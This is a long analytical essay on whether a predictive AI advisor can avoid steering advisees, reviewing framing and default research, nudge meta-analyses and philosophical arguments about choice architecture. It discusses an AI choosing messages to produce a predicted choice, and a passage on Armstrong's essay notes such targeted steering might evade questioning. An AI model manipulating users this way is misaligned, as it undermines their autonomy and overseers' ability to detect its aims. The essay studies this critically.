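# Whether a highly predictive AI advisor can avoid steering the people it advises

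## Advice, influence and the question of neutrality

People ask AI systems for advice about medical treatment, money, work and relationships. The wording of an answer can change what they decide, even when every version of it is true. This is a problem for a *predictive advisor*, an AI system that can foresee what a person will choose after each message it could send. Such a system seems to pick the person's choice when it picks its words, whether or not anybody wants it to. Whether it really does, and whether anyone should object, depends a good deal on what "steering" means.

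In an idealised case, a patient with an early cancer that either surgery or radiation could treat asks a predictive advisor which to have. She will choose surgery if it says that 90 of every 100 people who have the operation are alive five years later, but radiation if it says that 10 of every 100 are dead by then. She will also choose radiation if it starts with the side effects and leaves the survival figures for the end. If it declines to answer, she will keep the surgical appointment her clinic has already made. Everything the advisor could tell her is true, and it foresees all four outcomes, so whichever response it picks, it knows which treatment she will have as a result.

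To be neutral, the advisor could give her the figure both ways, but one version has to come first, and the order may also affect her choice. It could toss a coin to pick the message, which rules out favouritism but leaves her treatment to chance. It could also try to send whichever message leads to the choice she would have made unaided, but unaided she would have gone along with an appointment that somebody else made for her.

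Some developers have nonetheless written an ideal of neutrality into their rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public account of how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI also wants the assistant to support people's thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions", because it regards forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy. In one example, a user who is no longer sure of liking a boyfriend asks whether to break up. OpenAI rejects the reply "yes" and approves telling the user that only they can decide, then asking when things started to change. The approved reply gives no verdict, but it may still influence the user, because asking when things changed directs their attention to what went wrong rather than to what still goes well.

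### The basic terms

A *default* is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe one from their own workplace, the University of Chicago. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the university moved everyone to the new arrangement unless they told the payroll office otherwise. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, and practically every employee stood to gain. Yet Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if the university had asked people to return a form to switch, many professors, probably including themselves, would still not have returned it.

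A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. The patient's first two messages follow an example in the same article. In that example, people are far more likely to agree to a medical procedure when they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 percent are dead. Doctors show the effect as well.

A *nudge* is a change in presentation that predictably moves people's choices without removing options or changing incentives much. A tax office nudges people when it adds a line to its letters about others already following the rules. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025), which is critical of nudging overall, gives such messages as an example.

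*Choice architecture* is the deliberate arrangement of how options appear, by someone who knows how the arrangement affects choices. *Choice Architecture*, a chapter by Thaler, Sunstein and John Balz (2012), gives the example of a restaurant menu. The chef has chosen the food, but somebody still has to decide whether hot starters get their own heading, what order the dishes come in and where the prices go. The chapter also uses the term more widely, counting doctors who describe treatments to patients as choice architects and adding that most such people do not realise they are. Sunstein has elsewhere extended the idea to sunny days and steep hills, for which nobody is responsible. Koralus objects that, by the same reasoning, uncharted rainforest could be called garden architecture. The narrower sense is the relevant one for an advisor that foresees the effect of its words.

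*Autonomy* means governing one's own choices by one's own reasons and values. A driver who lets a navigation app pick the roads to a town she has chosen keeps her autonomy about where to go. If the app also picked the town, she might arrive just as quickly, but she would not have chosen where to go. Koralus distinguishes autonomy, or self-rule, from agency, which is the capacity to act effectively. A good advisor can clearly add to the patient's agency, but the worry is about her autonomy.

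### The cafeteria

The best-known argument that neutrality is impossible predates AI advisors of this kind. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food influences what people take. She could choose the order she thinks will leave her customers best off, choose one at random, or maliciously choose the one that will make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein admit that the first option is paternalistic, but ask who would recommend either of the others.

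Another option is for the director to give people what they would choose on their own, but the longer law review article argues that this is harder than it sounds. If the arrangement has a significant effect on what customers select, Sunstein and Thaler write, then their true "preferences" do not formally exist, so the director has nothing to copy. They limit the point to cases in which people lack settled preferences. They think that many employees have no firm view about how much to save across a range of reasonable rates, but that no framing would lead most people to save 99 percent of their income.

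This is the *inevitability argument* in its original form. The director has to put the food in some order, and every order influences what people eat, so influencing what people eat cannot in itself be wrong. The director can only choose which influence to have. Thaler and Sunstein apply the same reasoning to pensions, where an employer must decide what happens to workers who return no form. The employer could instead require every worker to choose, but Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is also an arrangement the employer selects, and that many workers would rather not have to choose.

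Thaler and Sunstein's argument that paternalism is unavoidable shifts between two meanings of the word, and the difference matters for AI advisors. By their own definition, a policy is paternalistic if somebody selects it *with the goal* of influencing people's choices for their benefit. But they then call "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices" unavoidable, and an effect does not need a goal. A cafeteria director who draws lots for the order of the dishes still affects what her customers eat, but she has not picked the order for that effect. Thaler and Sunstein in effect grant this in the later chapter, where they allow that a random order is "in one sense neutral". They object on practical grounds that it would scatter the ingredients of a salad along the line, and that if each school drew its own order, the children at some schools would eat worse than at others. Those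 may be good reasons not to draw lots, but a director could still do it.

### Three senses of steering

The patient's case allows a finer division than the cafeteria does, because her advisor knows more than the director.

*Influence* is the weakest sense. The advisor influences the patient if she would have chosen differently had it sent another available message, or none. For example, it influences her if she chooses surgery after seeing the survival figure but would have chosen radiation after seeing the figure for deaths. The advisor does not need to know this, and a printed leaflet can influence its readers in the same way. If she would choose surgery after any available message, or after none, no message influences her, however persuasive it sounds.

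*Foreseen influence* is influence that the advisor can predict when it chooses its message. The writer of the leaflet can predict little of the leaflet's influence. The cafeteria director knows that customers as a group take more of what comes early, but she does not know what the next person in the line will take. The predictive advisor can predict its influence on one particular patient.

*Targeted selection* is choosing a message because of the choice one predicts it will produce. Suppose two advisors both send the patient the survival figure, and both predict that she will then choose surgery. The first sends the figure because it presents every treatment to every patient in that form. The second sends it because the hospital that runs the advisor earns more from operations. If they had predicted that the figure would lead her to choose radiation, the first would still have sent it, but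 the second would have looked for a different message.

Targeted selection can be benign. An advisor might choose the message that leads a patient to the treatment that best fits her stated priorities, and she might thank it. *Manipulation* is wrongful influence, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. None of the three senses of steering settles by definition whether an influence is wrongful.

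This division applies to the choice of facts as well as to wording. In *The limits of corrigibility*, an essay on whether an AI can be helpful and still leave its user in control, Stuart Armstrong (2018) describes the valet of an ageing billionaire. The billionaire wants to look through the family albums before he divides his money among his grandnephews, but he will not have time for all of them. The valet can skew the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, even if every photograph is genuine. Armstrong thinks it would be much better to offer a representative selection, and better still to ask which qualities the billionaire wants to reward and select for those. In a second version, the billionaire wants to give to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. A representative selection is hard even to define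 here, because what the valet teaches will shape the standard by which the billionaire judges it.

Armstrong concludes that one has to judge such help by where the person ends up. In a comment beneath the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the answer is "to get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop, however pleasant the conversation had been. In the terms above, he wants to detect targeted selection. Armstrong doubted that questions would expose it, because an AI helping the billionaire with his will could answer that it was trying to let him write it as well as he can, and that might not even be a lie.

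### Why an advisor cannot aim at no influence

People who give advice ordinarily intend it to have influence, and people who seek it want it to. Trying to avoid these problems by asking advisors not to influence anyone would therefore conflict with the usual purpose of advice. A doctor who warns a patient that a new drug reacts badly with one she already takes hopes she will not take the new drug. The patient asks because she is prepared to let the answer change what she does. If no possible answer could change her decision, she would not need to ask in order to make it.

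OpenAI's rules contain cases of the same kind. If a user on a live video call is working beneath scaffolding that looks about to fall, the assistant should interrupt and urge the user to be careful. That is an attempt to change what the user does, and nobody would want the assistant to stay silent. So the instruction not to influence people's conclusions can hardly mean that the assistant should have no effect on them. It makes more sense when read with the ban on an independent agenda, as a rule about what reasons an assistant may have for choosing its words.

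An advisor that ignored its effects on people would explain things badly. To explain radiation to a patient, for example, it should drop an explanation that it expects to confuse her and try one that it expects her to follow. Choosing words for their predicted effect on her understanding is different from choosing them for their effect on which treatment she chooses. It is less certain how far the two can be separated in practice, because what she understands will affect her choice.

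### The argument under test

With these terms, one can set out the case against the predictive advisor in steps:

1. The way an advisor presents true information affects what the person chooses.
2. The advisor must present the information in some way, and silence has effects of its own.
3. A predictive advisor foresees what the person will choose after each message it could send.
4. Therefore, when it chooses its message, the advisor settles what the person chooses.

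Experiments on defaults, order and wording bear on premise 1, and the size of the effects matters as much as their existence, because the conclusion holds for this patient only if at least two of the available messages would lead *her* to different treatments. Koralus doubts that such cases are as common as popular books suggest. He argues that researchers have to work hard to find systematic framing effects, and that for many choices a large class of equivalent descriptions gives roughly the same results on average. He adds that experience of trading weakens at least one famous effect, and that some researchers find no evidence for nudges at all once they correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

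Premise 2 repeats the cafeteria argument. Studies of disclosure and of *active choice*, in which there is no default and the person has to state a choice, test whether some ways of presenting options have much less influence than others. If they do, the fact that the advisor must present things somehow would matter less than it first appears. Koralus also denies that the need for some presentation makes choice architecture inevitable. He points out that many old cities have a layout that grew up gradually without anyone planning it.

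Evidence on how well current systems predict and influence individuals is relevant to premise 3. An advisor who knows that most patients prefer surgery after reading a survival figure has the same kind of knowledge as the cafeteria director, which is far less than knowing what one patient will do. But with repeated advice, a person may become easier to predict because they come to rely on the advisor.

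The last step depends on what "settles" means. It may mean only that the patient's choice depends on the message and that the advisor knows how, which is foreseen influence. Or it may mean that the advisor decides which treatment she will have and picks the words to match, which is targeted selection. The premises support the first reading fairly directly, provided that her choice does vary with the message. Establishing the second also requires knowing how the advisor uses its forecast, and whether an advisor with such a forecast can choose its words without using it.

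## How much defaults, order and wording change choices

The best support for Premise 1, that presentation affects what people choose, comes from research on defaults. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people are donors only if they sign up, and another imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they opt out. Both groups could change their status with a mouse click. A third group had to choose without a default. In the end, 42 percent of the opt-in group were donors, compared with 82 percent of the opt-out group and 79 percent of the group with no default.

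If the groups were alike and nobody picks an option just to defy the default, a gap of 40 points means that the default decided the answer for about 40 percent of people. Of the rest, about 42 percent of all people would be donors under either rule and 18 percent under neither. We can't tell from the experiment who the 40 percent are, because each participant saw only one version. With so few people in each group, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower.

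The gap between countries is wider. Johnson and Goldstein compared organ donation consent rates across European countries, counting people as consenting if they had opted in or, where the law presumes consent, had not opted out. In the four opt-in countries, the rate ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 27.5 percent in the Netherlands, where a campaign had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register. In the opt-out countries, it ranged from 86 percent in Sweden to more than 99.9 percent in Austria. But changing one's status in real life required forms, phone calls or letters, and many of those counted as consenting may never have considered the question.

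Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raises donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Families can object even when the dead person had registered as a donor, and doctors hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a later review, treats the opt-out rule as one factor among many and also urges policymakers to invest in transplant services.

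### Why people keep the default

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why defaults have this effect. Changing a default takes effort, including the effort of thinking about an unpleasant subject. People may also take the default as advice from whoever set it. Or they may treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains. Effort cannot explain much of the gap in the online experiment, where changing the default took one click. It probably matters more in Chile, where people could once opt out of donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

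Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, examined which of these reasons matters most. Two trained raters scored how strongly each reason would apply, given the design of each published default experiment. Defaults had larger effects where the raters thought the default implied a stronger endorsement or seemed more like the status quo. Ratings of effort were unrelated to the size of the effect. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments varied it much and the raters agreed only moderately about it.

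When a default comes from an advisor, endorsement is probably the most important reason people follow it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which people followed defaults less when they distrusted whoever set them. Someone who consults an advisor presumably trusts it somewhat. If it gives her a form with surgery already ticked, she can reasonably read the tick as a recommendation. The default then works partly by giving her information, and following it is not obviously a mistake.

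### The size of default effects

Jachimowicz and colleagues also carried out a *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average. It covered 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out rules and 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out rule raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. On this measure, called *d*, researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

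The results varied widely. Forty-six of the comparisons showed a clear positive effect and ten showed no clear effect. In the other two, people were less likely to take an option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people have weaker preferences about what they buy. Most of the variation remained unexplained even after they accounted for the studies' subject matter, their design and the three psychological reasons.

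Defaults also do well in other collections of studies. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which compares many types of nudge, 14 default effects average 0.58, although the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. Faunalytics, in *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*, discusses a review of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat-eating. Defaults were the only type that worked, and they made up just 12 of the 78.

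Jachimowicz and colleagues included only comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, so their 27-point figure measures the difference between two opposite defaults. The difference between a default and no default can be much smaller, which matters when estimating how far an advisor can move someone. In the organ donation experiment, the opt-out group and the group with no default differed by only three points, so nearly all of the gap between opt-in and opt-out came from the opt-in rule reducing the share of people who agreed to donate.

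### The same facts in different words

An advisor that sets no default still has to describe the options. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Different groups received the same treatment results in different forms. Patients, students and doctors all found surgery substantially more attractive when they saw the chance of living than when they saw the chance of dying.

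People also chose surgery more often when McNeil and colleagues named the treatments instead of leaving them anonymous, and when the researchers gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving for various periods. These changes alter what information people have, so they are not strictly framing effects. But in almost every answer, an advisor chooses which information to give, and it can do so without stating anything false.

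*Puzzle*, a teaching page from Statistics.com, gives figures for an experiment of this type on doctors. Among those who read that 90 percent of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84 percent chose surgery, compared with 50 percent of those who read that 10 percent die in the first month. If the two groups were alike, the choice depended on the wording for at least a third of these doctors and at most two thirds. The upper limit rests on the odd assumption that everyone who refused surgery after reading about survival would have accepted it after reading about deaths.

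To explain framing effects, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argue in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) that people tend to avoid risks when they see the outcomes as gains and to accept risks when they see the outcomes as losses. This tendency alone would not produce the surgery result, because surgery carries the greater immediate risk and people chose it less often when they read about deaths. The extra weight that people give to losses fits the result better, because ten deaths may seem a stronger reason against an operation than having ninety survivors instead of a hundred. Patients may also take the wording as a hint, since a doctor who chooses to mention deaths might seem to be warning them.

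Framing effects appear smaller than default effects on average. Jachimowicz and colleagues compare their average default effect of 0.68 with the 0.31 found in an earlier meta-analysis of framing in risky choices.

The effect of order is harder to isolate. *Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) discusses an experiment in which 750 people imagined choosing dinner from a menu with two vegetarian dishes and six others. People were somewhat less likely to choose a vegetarian dish when those dishes had their own section. But that section came last, whereas the ordinary menu had a vegetarian dish at the top, so the order could have caused the difference. In a later experiment, the researchers balanced the order and still found an effect in the same direction. Grouping therefore seems to matter in itself, but these results don't show how much order matters.

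### The dispute about nudges in general

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) collected 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications. The nudges included defaults and framing, but also other methods such as text-message reminders, and the average effect size was 0.43. The true average is probably lower, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a nudge that works than one that does nothing. Two teams soon used the same data to estimate how many disappointing results were missing and correct the average for them.

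Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated an average effect of 0.04. The data fitted an average of zero and an average above zero about equally well, so the result does not show that the average is zero. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11, with weak evidence of an effect. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information and for nudges that assist people, for example with reminders. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their main estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43.

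In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as an exception to the title's claim.

Later work has not settled the figure. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, also corrected for *p-hacking*, in which researchers rerun or adjust their work until a result looks statistically significant, and estimated the average at 0.17. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses that together cover more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was small and positive before correction for publication bias, and statistically indistinguishable from zero afterwards.

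That synthesis rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality and found no characteristic that reliably marked out the nudges that work. Stehlík concludes that nobody can yet tell the successful nudges from statistical accidents. If so, we cannot discard the average and point to defaults. This seems too pessimistic about defaults. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies, they found signs that *larger* effects were missing, and filling the gaps raised their estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. However, they warn that a related test is unreliable when results vary this much. We can be confident that defaults often have sizeable effects, but much less confident about the exact size.

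### How a small average can hide large effects

Defaults can have large effects even though nudges have almost none on average, because most nudges are not defaults. If one nudge in ten were a default with an effect of 0.68 and the other nine did nothing, the average would be 0.07. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar corrected average, 0.063, across 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other attempts to change behaviour, with a great deal of unexplained variation.

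Many nudges may have no effect on average. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages meant to improve people's health by telling them what others do or approve of. The published results showed a small benefit, but it disappeared after correction, leaving moderate evidence of no average effect. The tax office's line about other people following the rules is the same general type of message, though it has a different purpose.

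Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026), a research blog post, refitted the models behind the two corrections from 2022 and found that effects varied widely around averages near zero. The models treat this variation as symmetrical, which implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. Even if the models are right, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 in one and 0.44 in the other.

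Simmons and colleagues think averages over such different things mean very little. The largest effect on food choices in the data, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they got bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, a researcher on that study, told them it had involved no nudge. Simmons and colleagues also object to the finding by Maier and colleagues that financial nudges have an average effect of zero, with no evidence of variation between them. Taken literally, this would mean that setting a default for car insurance has no effect on what people buy. They find it more plausible that the corrections do not work.

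### How far the premise survives

Koralus disputes the word "always" in the inevitability argument. He grants that even a compulsory question about joining a pension plan might tip the answer, since either "accept" or "reject" has to come first. Every question must have some frame, but that does not mean another frame would have changed the answer.

He also accepts, in Sunstein's defense, that some choices have to keep their defaults because people do not have enough attention to consider every choice actively. That makes some default effects hard to avoid, but it does not mean that every choice depends on how it is presented.

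The evidence supports Koralus in rejecting the universal claim. Some defaults have no detectable effect, and even in the most striking experiments many participants would have made the same choice under either version. Premise 1 should therefore say only that the way an advisor presents true information *can* affect a person's choice. An effect is most likely when the advisor sets a default that looks like a recommendation or the status quo, and probably when the person has no firm preference. It is less likely when the advisor only rewords a sentence.

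Yet Koralus's claim that equivalent descriptions often give much the same results is about average results, and a frame that doesn't change the average may still change many individual choices. Imagine 100 patients choosing between surgery and radiation, and two truthful messages, one about survival and one about side effects. Twenty patients would choose surgery after either message, and twenty would choose radiation after either. Thirty would choose surgery only after the message about survival, and the other thirty only after the message about side effects. If researchers sent everyone the same message, 50 patients would choose surgery whichever message it was, so the average effect of switching messages would be zero. But an advisor that knew how each patient would react could get as many as 80 or as few as 20 to choose surgery by choosing which message to send to each.

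The researchers would see the same averages if 50 of the patients chose surgery and 50 chose radiation whichever message they read. In that case, no advisor could change anyone's choice with these two messages. So a small average effect doesn't show whether an advisor could change many choices or few by fitting messages to individuals. Most experiments also test a few fixed messages, while an AI advisor can write new ones for each person.

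Simmons and colleagues examine an experiment that shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. Of 46 adolescents, some got text messages twice a day reminding them to go to bed on time, and the rest got none. The reminders had no detectable effect on how long the whole group slept. Among the 20 white participants, those who got reminders slept longer. Among the others, those who got reminders slept less, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The messages may have helped some teenagers and kept others awake, but differences between groups this small often arise by chance. To find out, researchers would have to predict how particular people will respond to particular messages and then test those predictions.

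## How reliable prediction turns a choice of words into control

Suppose an advisor knew how each patient would respond to each message. Let M be the set of true and relevant messages the advisor could send a particular patient, and let c(m) be the treatment she chooses after message m, once she has asked any further questions or sought a second opinion. If c(m) is the same for every message in M, the advisor's choice of message doesn't affect her treatment, but if c(m) varies, choosing the message also means choosing the treatment.

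Take two invented patients, Ana and Ben, who each have to choose between surgery and radiation. The advisor can give them the results as survival figures or as mortality figures, and it can describe either treatment first, so it has four messages. Their responses, which are also invented, are as follows:

| What the advisor sends | Ana chooses | Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Survival figures, surgery first | Surgery | Surgery |
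| Survival figures, radiation first | Surgery | Surgery |
| Mortality figures, surgery first | Radiation | Surgery |
| Mortality figures, radiation first | Radiation | Surgery |
| Nothing | Surgery, after reading a brochure | Surgery |

Ben's column of identical answers shows that prediction alone gives the advisor no power. The advisor can predict exactly what he will do, but none of these messages would change it. With Ana, it can get either treatment by choosing the figures, although the order makes no difference to her. Even then, it can only bring about choices that one of its messages would lead her to make. It cannot get her to leave the tumour alone and have regular scans, for example, if no true message would lead her to do so.

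The forecast does not change how Ana responds. She would also choose surgery after reading survival figures in a leaflet. But unlike the leaflet's author, the advisor knows that the figures determine her treatment.

Real people are less predictable than this. Suppose instead that Ana has an 80 percent chance of choosing surgery if she sees survival figures and a 30 percent chance if she sees mortality figures (these numbers are also invented). The advisor can still change her chance of choosing surgery by 50 percentage points through its choice of message, though it can no longer determine her treatment. How much control it has depends on how much the message shifts her choice and how well the advisor knows this effect.

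### Silence as a message

Staying silent does not solve the advisor's problem, because Ana still has to decide. She picks up a brochure at the clinic, reads the survival figures in it, and chooses surgery. If the advisor knows about the brochure, it can foresee this as easily as it foresees her response to its own words. Silence therefore belongs in the model as a fifth message, and for Ana it has the same result as sending the survival figures.

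Ignoring an advisor's option to stay silent can make it look less influential than it is. Suppose a hospital rule allowed the advisor to give only mortality figures. Ana would choose radiation after either of the two remaining messages, so the choice between them would not affect her decision. But the advisor would still influence her by answering, because she would choose surgery if it stayed silent.

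Silence does differ from an answer, because someone else wrote the brochure and knew nothing about Ana. This might seem to make the advisor less responsible for what she then chooses.

### The revised inevitability argument

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that it makes very little difference. They concede much of what critics have said about the original cafeteria argument. A cafeteria director can avoid paternalism by arranging the food for profit. She can even avoid nudging, in the strict sense, by putting the desserts so far away that they are a real nuisance to get. Every arrangement will influence people somehow, but opponents of nudging already accept that. Ivanković and Moles therefore base their version of the argument on what the person in charge knows.

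Carolyn, a fictional school cafeteria manager, can predict the effects of every possible layout, including the one she would get by doing nothing. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article about promoting healthy eating and complains that she is manipulating him. She replies that she has a fairly good idea of how any layout would affect her customers. Since she has to have a layout, she cannot avoid choosing it with that knowledge.

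Naïve Bill has spent only a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of just one cafeteria layout. If he takes over a cafeteria and uses that layout, Ivanković and Moles think the customer has a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have used a layout whose effects he did not know.

In a sequel, the customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put the food in nearly the same order. The next manager, James, knows as much about behaviour as Carolyn. He foresees the layout's effect and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has the same grounds for complaint against James as against Carolyn, whatever those grounds are.

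These cases depend on the difference between controlling an environment and controlling its effects. Anyone who can move the food controls the environment, but to control the effects they must also be able to predict what moving the food will do. Bill controls the effects only when he uses his one layout, whereas Carolyn controls them whichever layout she picks. Similarly, anyone who can choose what to send Ana controls the message, but only someone who also knows how she will respond controls the effect on her treatment. This control over effects is foreseen influence, and it does not require targeted selection, because the advisor may know what effect a message will have without choosing it for that effect.

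Ivanković and Moles conclude that people who can reliably predict the effects of every available arrangement, including the existing one, inevitably take control of those effects. It then matters little, morally, whether they change the arrangement or leave it alone. They think the case is even stronger when there is no existing arrangement, as with a new building or a new regulation that needs a default. An advisor answering Ana is mostly in this position, since it has no earlier answer to leave in place. The brochure is comparable to the layout James inherited only if the advisor stays silent.

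### Acting, omitting, intending and foreseeing

Many people think that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it, and that intending harm is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. So perhaps Carolyn could avoid blame by leaving the layout alone, or by choosing a layout for its looks.

Against the first distinction, Ivanković and Moles argue that someone who can foresee an effect and prevent it is accountable for allowing it. Their example is food with added iron, which would benefit most customers but could badly harm those with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. A manager who knowingly displayed this food prominently would be accountable for the harm, even if she did not want it. Ivanković and Moles think she would be similarly accountable if she found the food already there and left it. They do not claim that acts and omissions are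 always morally equal.

Grill (2014) had reached a similar view by a different argument in *Expanding the Nudge*. Grill argues that no artificial choice context is morally neutral, so if changing one would have no drawbacks, leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it. The condition matters because a change can bring new risks or upset people's legitimate expectations. But sending Ana a paragraph has almost no drawbacks, so if the advisor knows that the brochure will lead her to surgery, it needs a justification for staying silent as well.

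Their argument about intention is weaker. Ivanković and Moles cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who thinks that once we understand how choices work, we have to arrange things knowingly, which "in a sense" forces intentionality on us. They also cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged that someone had intentionally caused a harm that was only a foreseen side effect. They acknowledge that people usually did not judge foreseen benefits to be intentional. Even for harms, we can't infer from what people call intentional whether the difference between intending and foreseeing matters morally.

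Ivanković and Moles leave open how far prediction narrows this difference, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the difference still affects what is permissible. One way to meet that burden is to look at all hundred patients from the earlier example, including the sixty whose choice depends on the message. If an advisor foresees every response but always sends the survival message because that is its standard text, fifty patients will choose surgery. If it instead picks each patient's message to lead them to surgery, eighty will choose it.

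When both advisors send a patient the survival message, they do the same thing with the same knowledge. But over the whole group, the second advisor's aim changes thirty people's treatment. Carolyn's intentions can't have this effect within a single lunch queue, because all her customers see the same layout. Intention matters more for an advisor that can send each person a different message.

### What the critics can still say

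The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch are among the critics Ivanković and Moles set out to answer. In a 2010 essay, which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they also write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the choices would have been just as flawed without it. They contrast an employer who offers a new pension plan, which gives workers another option, with one who designs the plan around workers' weaknesses to get them to save more.

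Carolyn can answer part of this by pointing out that if she knows what will happen under every layout, her will affects the outcome even when she does nothing. But Hausman and Welch also object to what people aim at when they shape others' choices. They argue that trying to persuade someone with facts and valid arguments differs from trying to exploit their inattention, even if nobody ever persuades by reason alone because a soft smile or an air of authority always has some influence. An advisor that must send Ana something can still try to help her understand the figures, so having to send a message does not excuse counting on her to misunderstand them.

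The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff puts even more weight on intention. In a passage that Grill quotes, he calls nudges manipulative first of all because "the government employs them with the intention of affecting people's choices". Grill grants that governments can often avoid such intentions. A city could design a park purely for beauty and low cost, and its open lawns would encourage people to play sport as a side effect. Yet Grill denies that the intention is a problem in itself. Someone who chooses the warning sign for a power station that is most likely to make people careful has done nothing wrong. The problem arises when the aim is not among the chooser's legitimate concerns.

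*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* similarly argues that because choice architects unavoidably contribute to what people choose, they may consider the content of those choices, and that doing so often falls within their legitimate sphere of control. The limits of that sphere are less clear for an advisor. A city hires a park designer to decide where the benches go, and how people use them is part of the job, whereas Ana asks for help with a decision that remains hers. The advisor may choose its words with their effects in mind, but this does not obviously entitle it to choose her treatment.

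Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, add that people can sometimes make the presentation neutral, and that education or better design could make this possible more often. The message model suggests that an advisor could describe the options neutrally and still know the message's effect. If the advisor gave Ana both the survival and the mortality figures, the description would be more balanced than with either alone, but the advisor would still foresee what she would choose after reading it.

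The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objects that influence is inevitable only while people remain subject to it. For example, asking people to give reasons for their choices can reduce framing effects. If this worked perfectly on Ana, she would become like Ben, and her choice would no longer depend on the figures. Ivanković and Moles reply with the case of Jeff, a student who reads Carolyn's posters about how the cafeteria can influence him. He thinks carefully about lunch for a while, but stops noticing the posters once he gets busy with exams, because nobody has enough attention to reflect on every choice.

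This reply works well for lunch but less well for cancer treatment. Ana may make this decision only once, and she has every reason to give it her attention. The figures might still influence her after she has thought hard about them, but Jeff's forgetfulness is not evidence that they would.

Another objection is that we could keep experts like Carolyn out of such jobs, or pick layouts at random. Ivanković and Moles reply that behavioural knowledge is spreading too widely to keep experts out, and that random layouts could be harmful. They concede that we could conceivably remove the choice architect in some cases. This may be easier with software than with people, since a developer could leave out the forecasting or withhold the forecasts from the component that writes the messages. Ivanković and Moles mention AI only to say that it might eliminate the role of choice architect in the distant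 future, but a predictive advisor would take over that role.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, describes critics who think that nudges are too inconspicuous for individuals or democracies to control properly, and so give governments uncontrolled power, or "alien control", over citizens. Their objection still stands if a knowledgeable choice architect cannot avoid having control, and the fact that she cannot avoid it could even strengthen the case for checks on how she uses it.

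### From whether to influence to which way

Ivanković and Moles distinguish the form of an influence, such as whether somebody designed it, from its content, meaning what it leads people to do. In the cases they discuss, only the content determines whether an arrangement is permissible, so they do not claim that Carolyn may arrange the food however she likes. If nobody designed one cafeteria's layout for its effects and another's was designed to promote healthy food, the lack of design does not count in favour of the first, though this alone does not show that the second is better.

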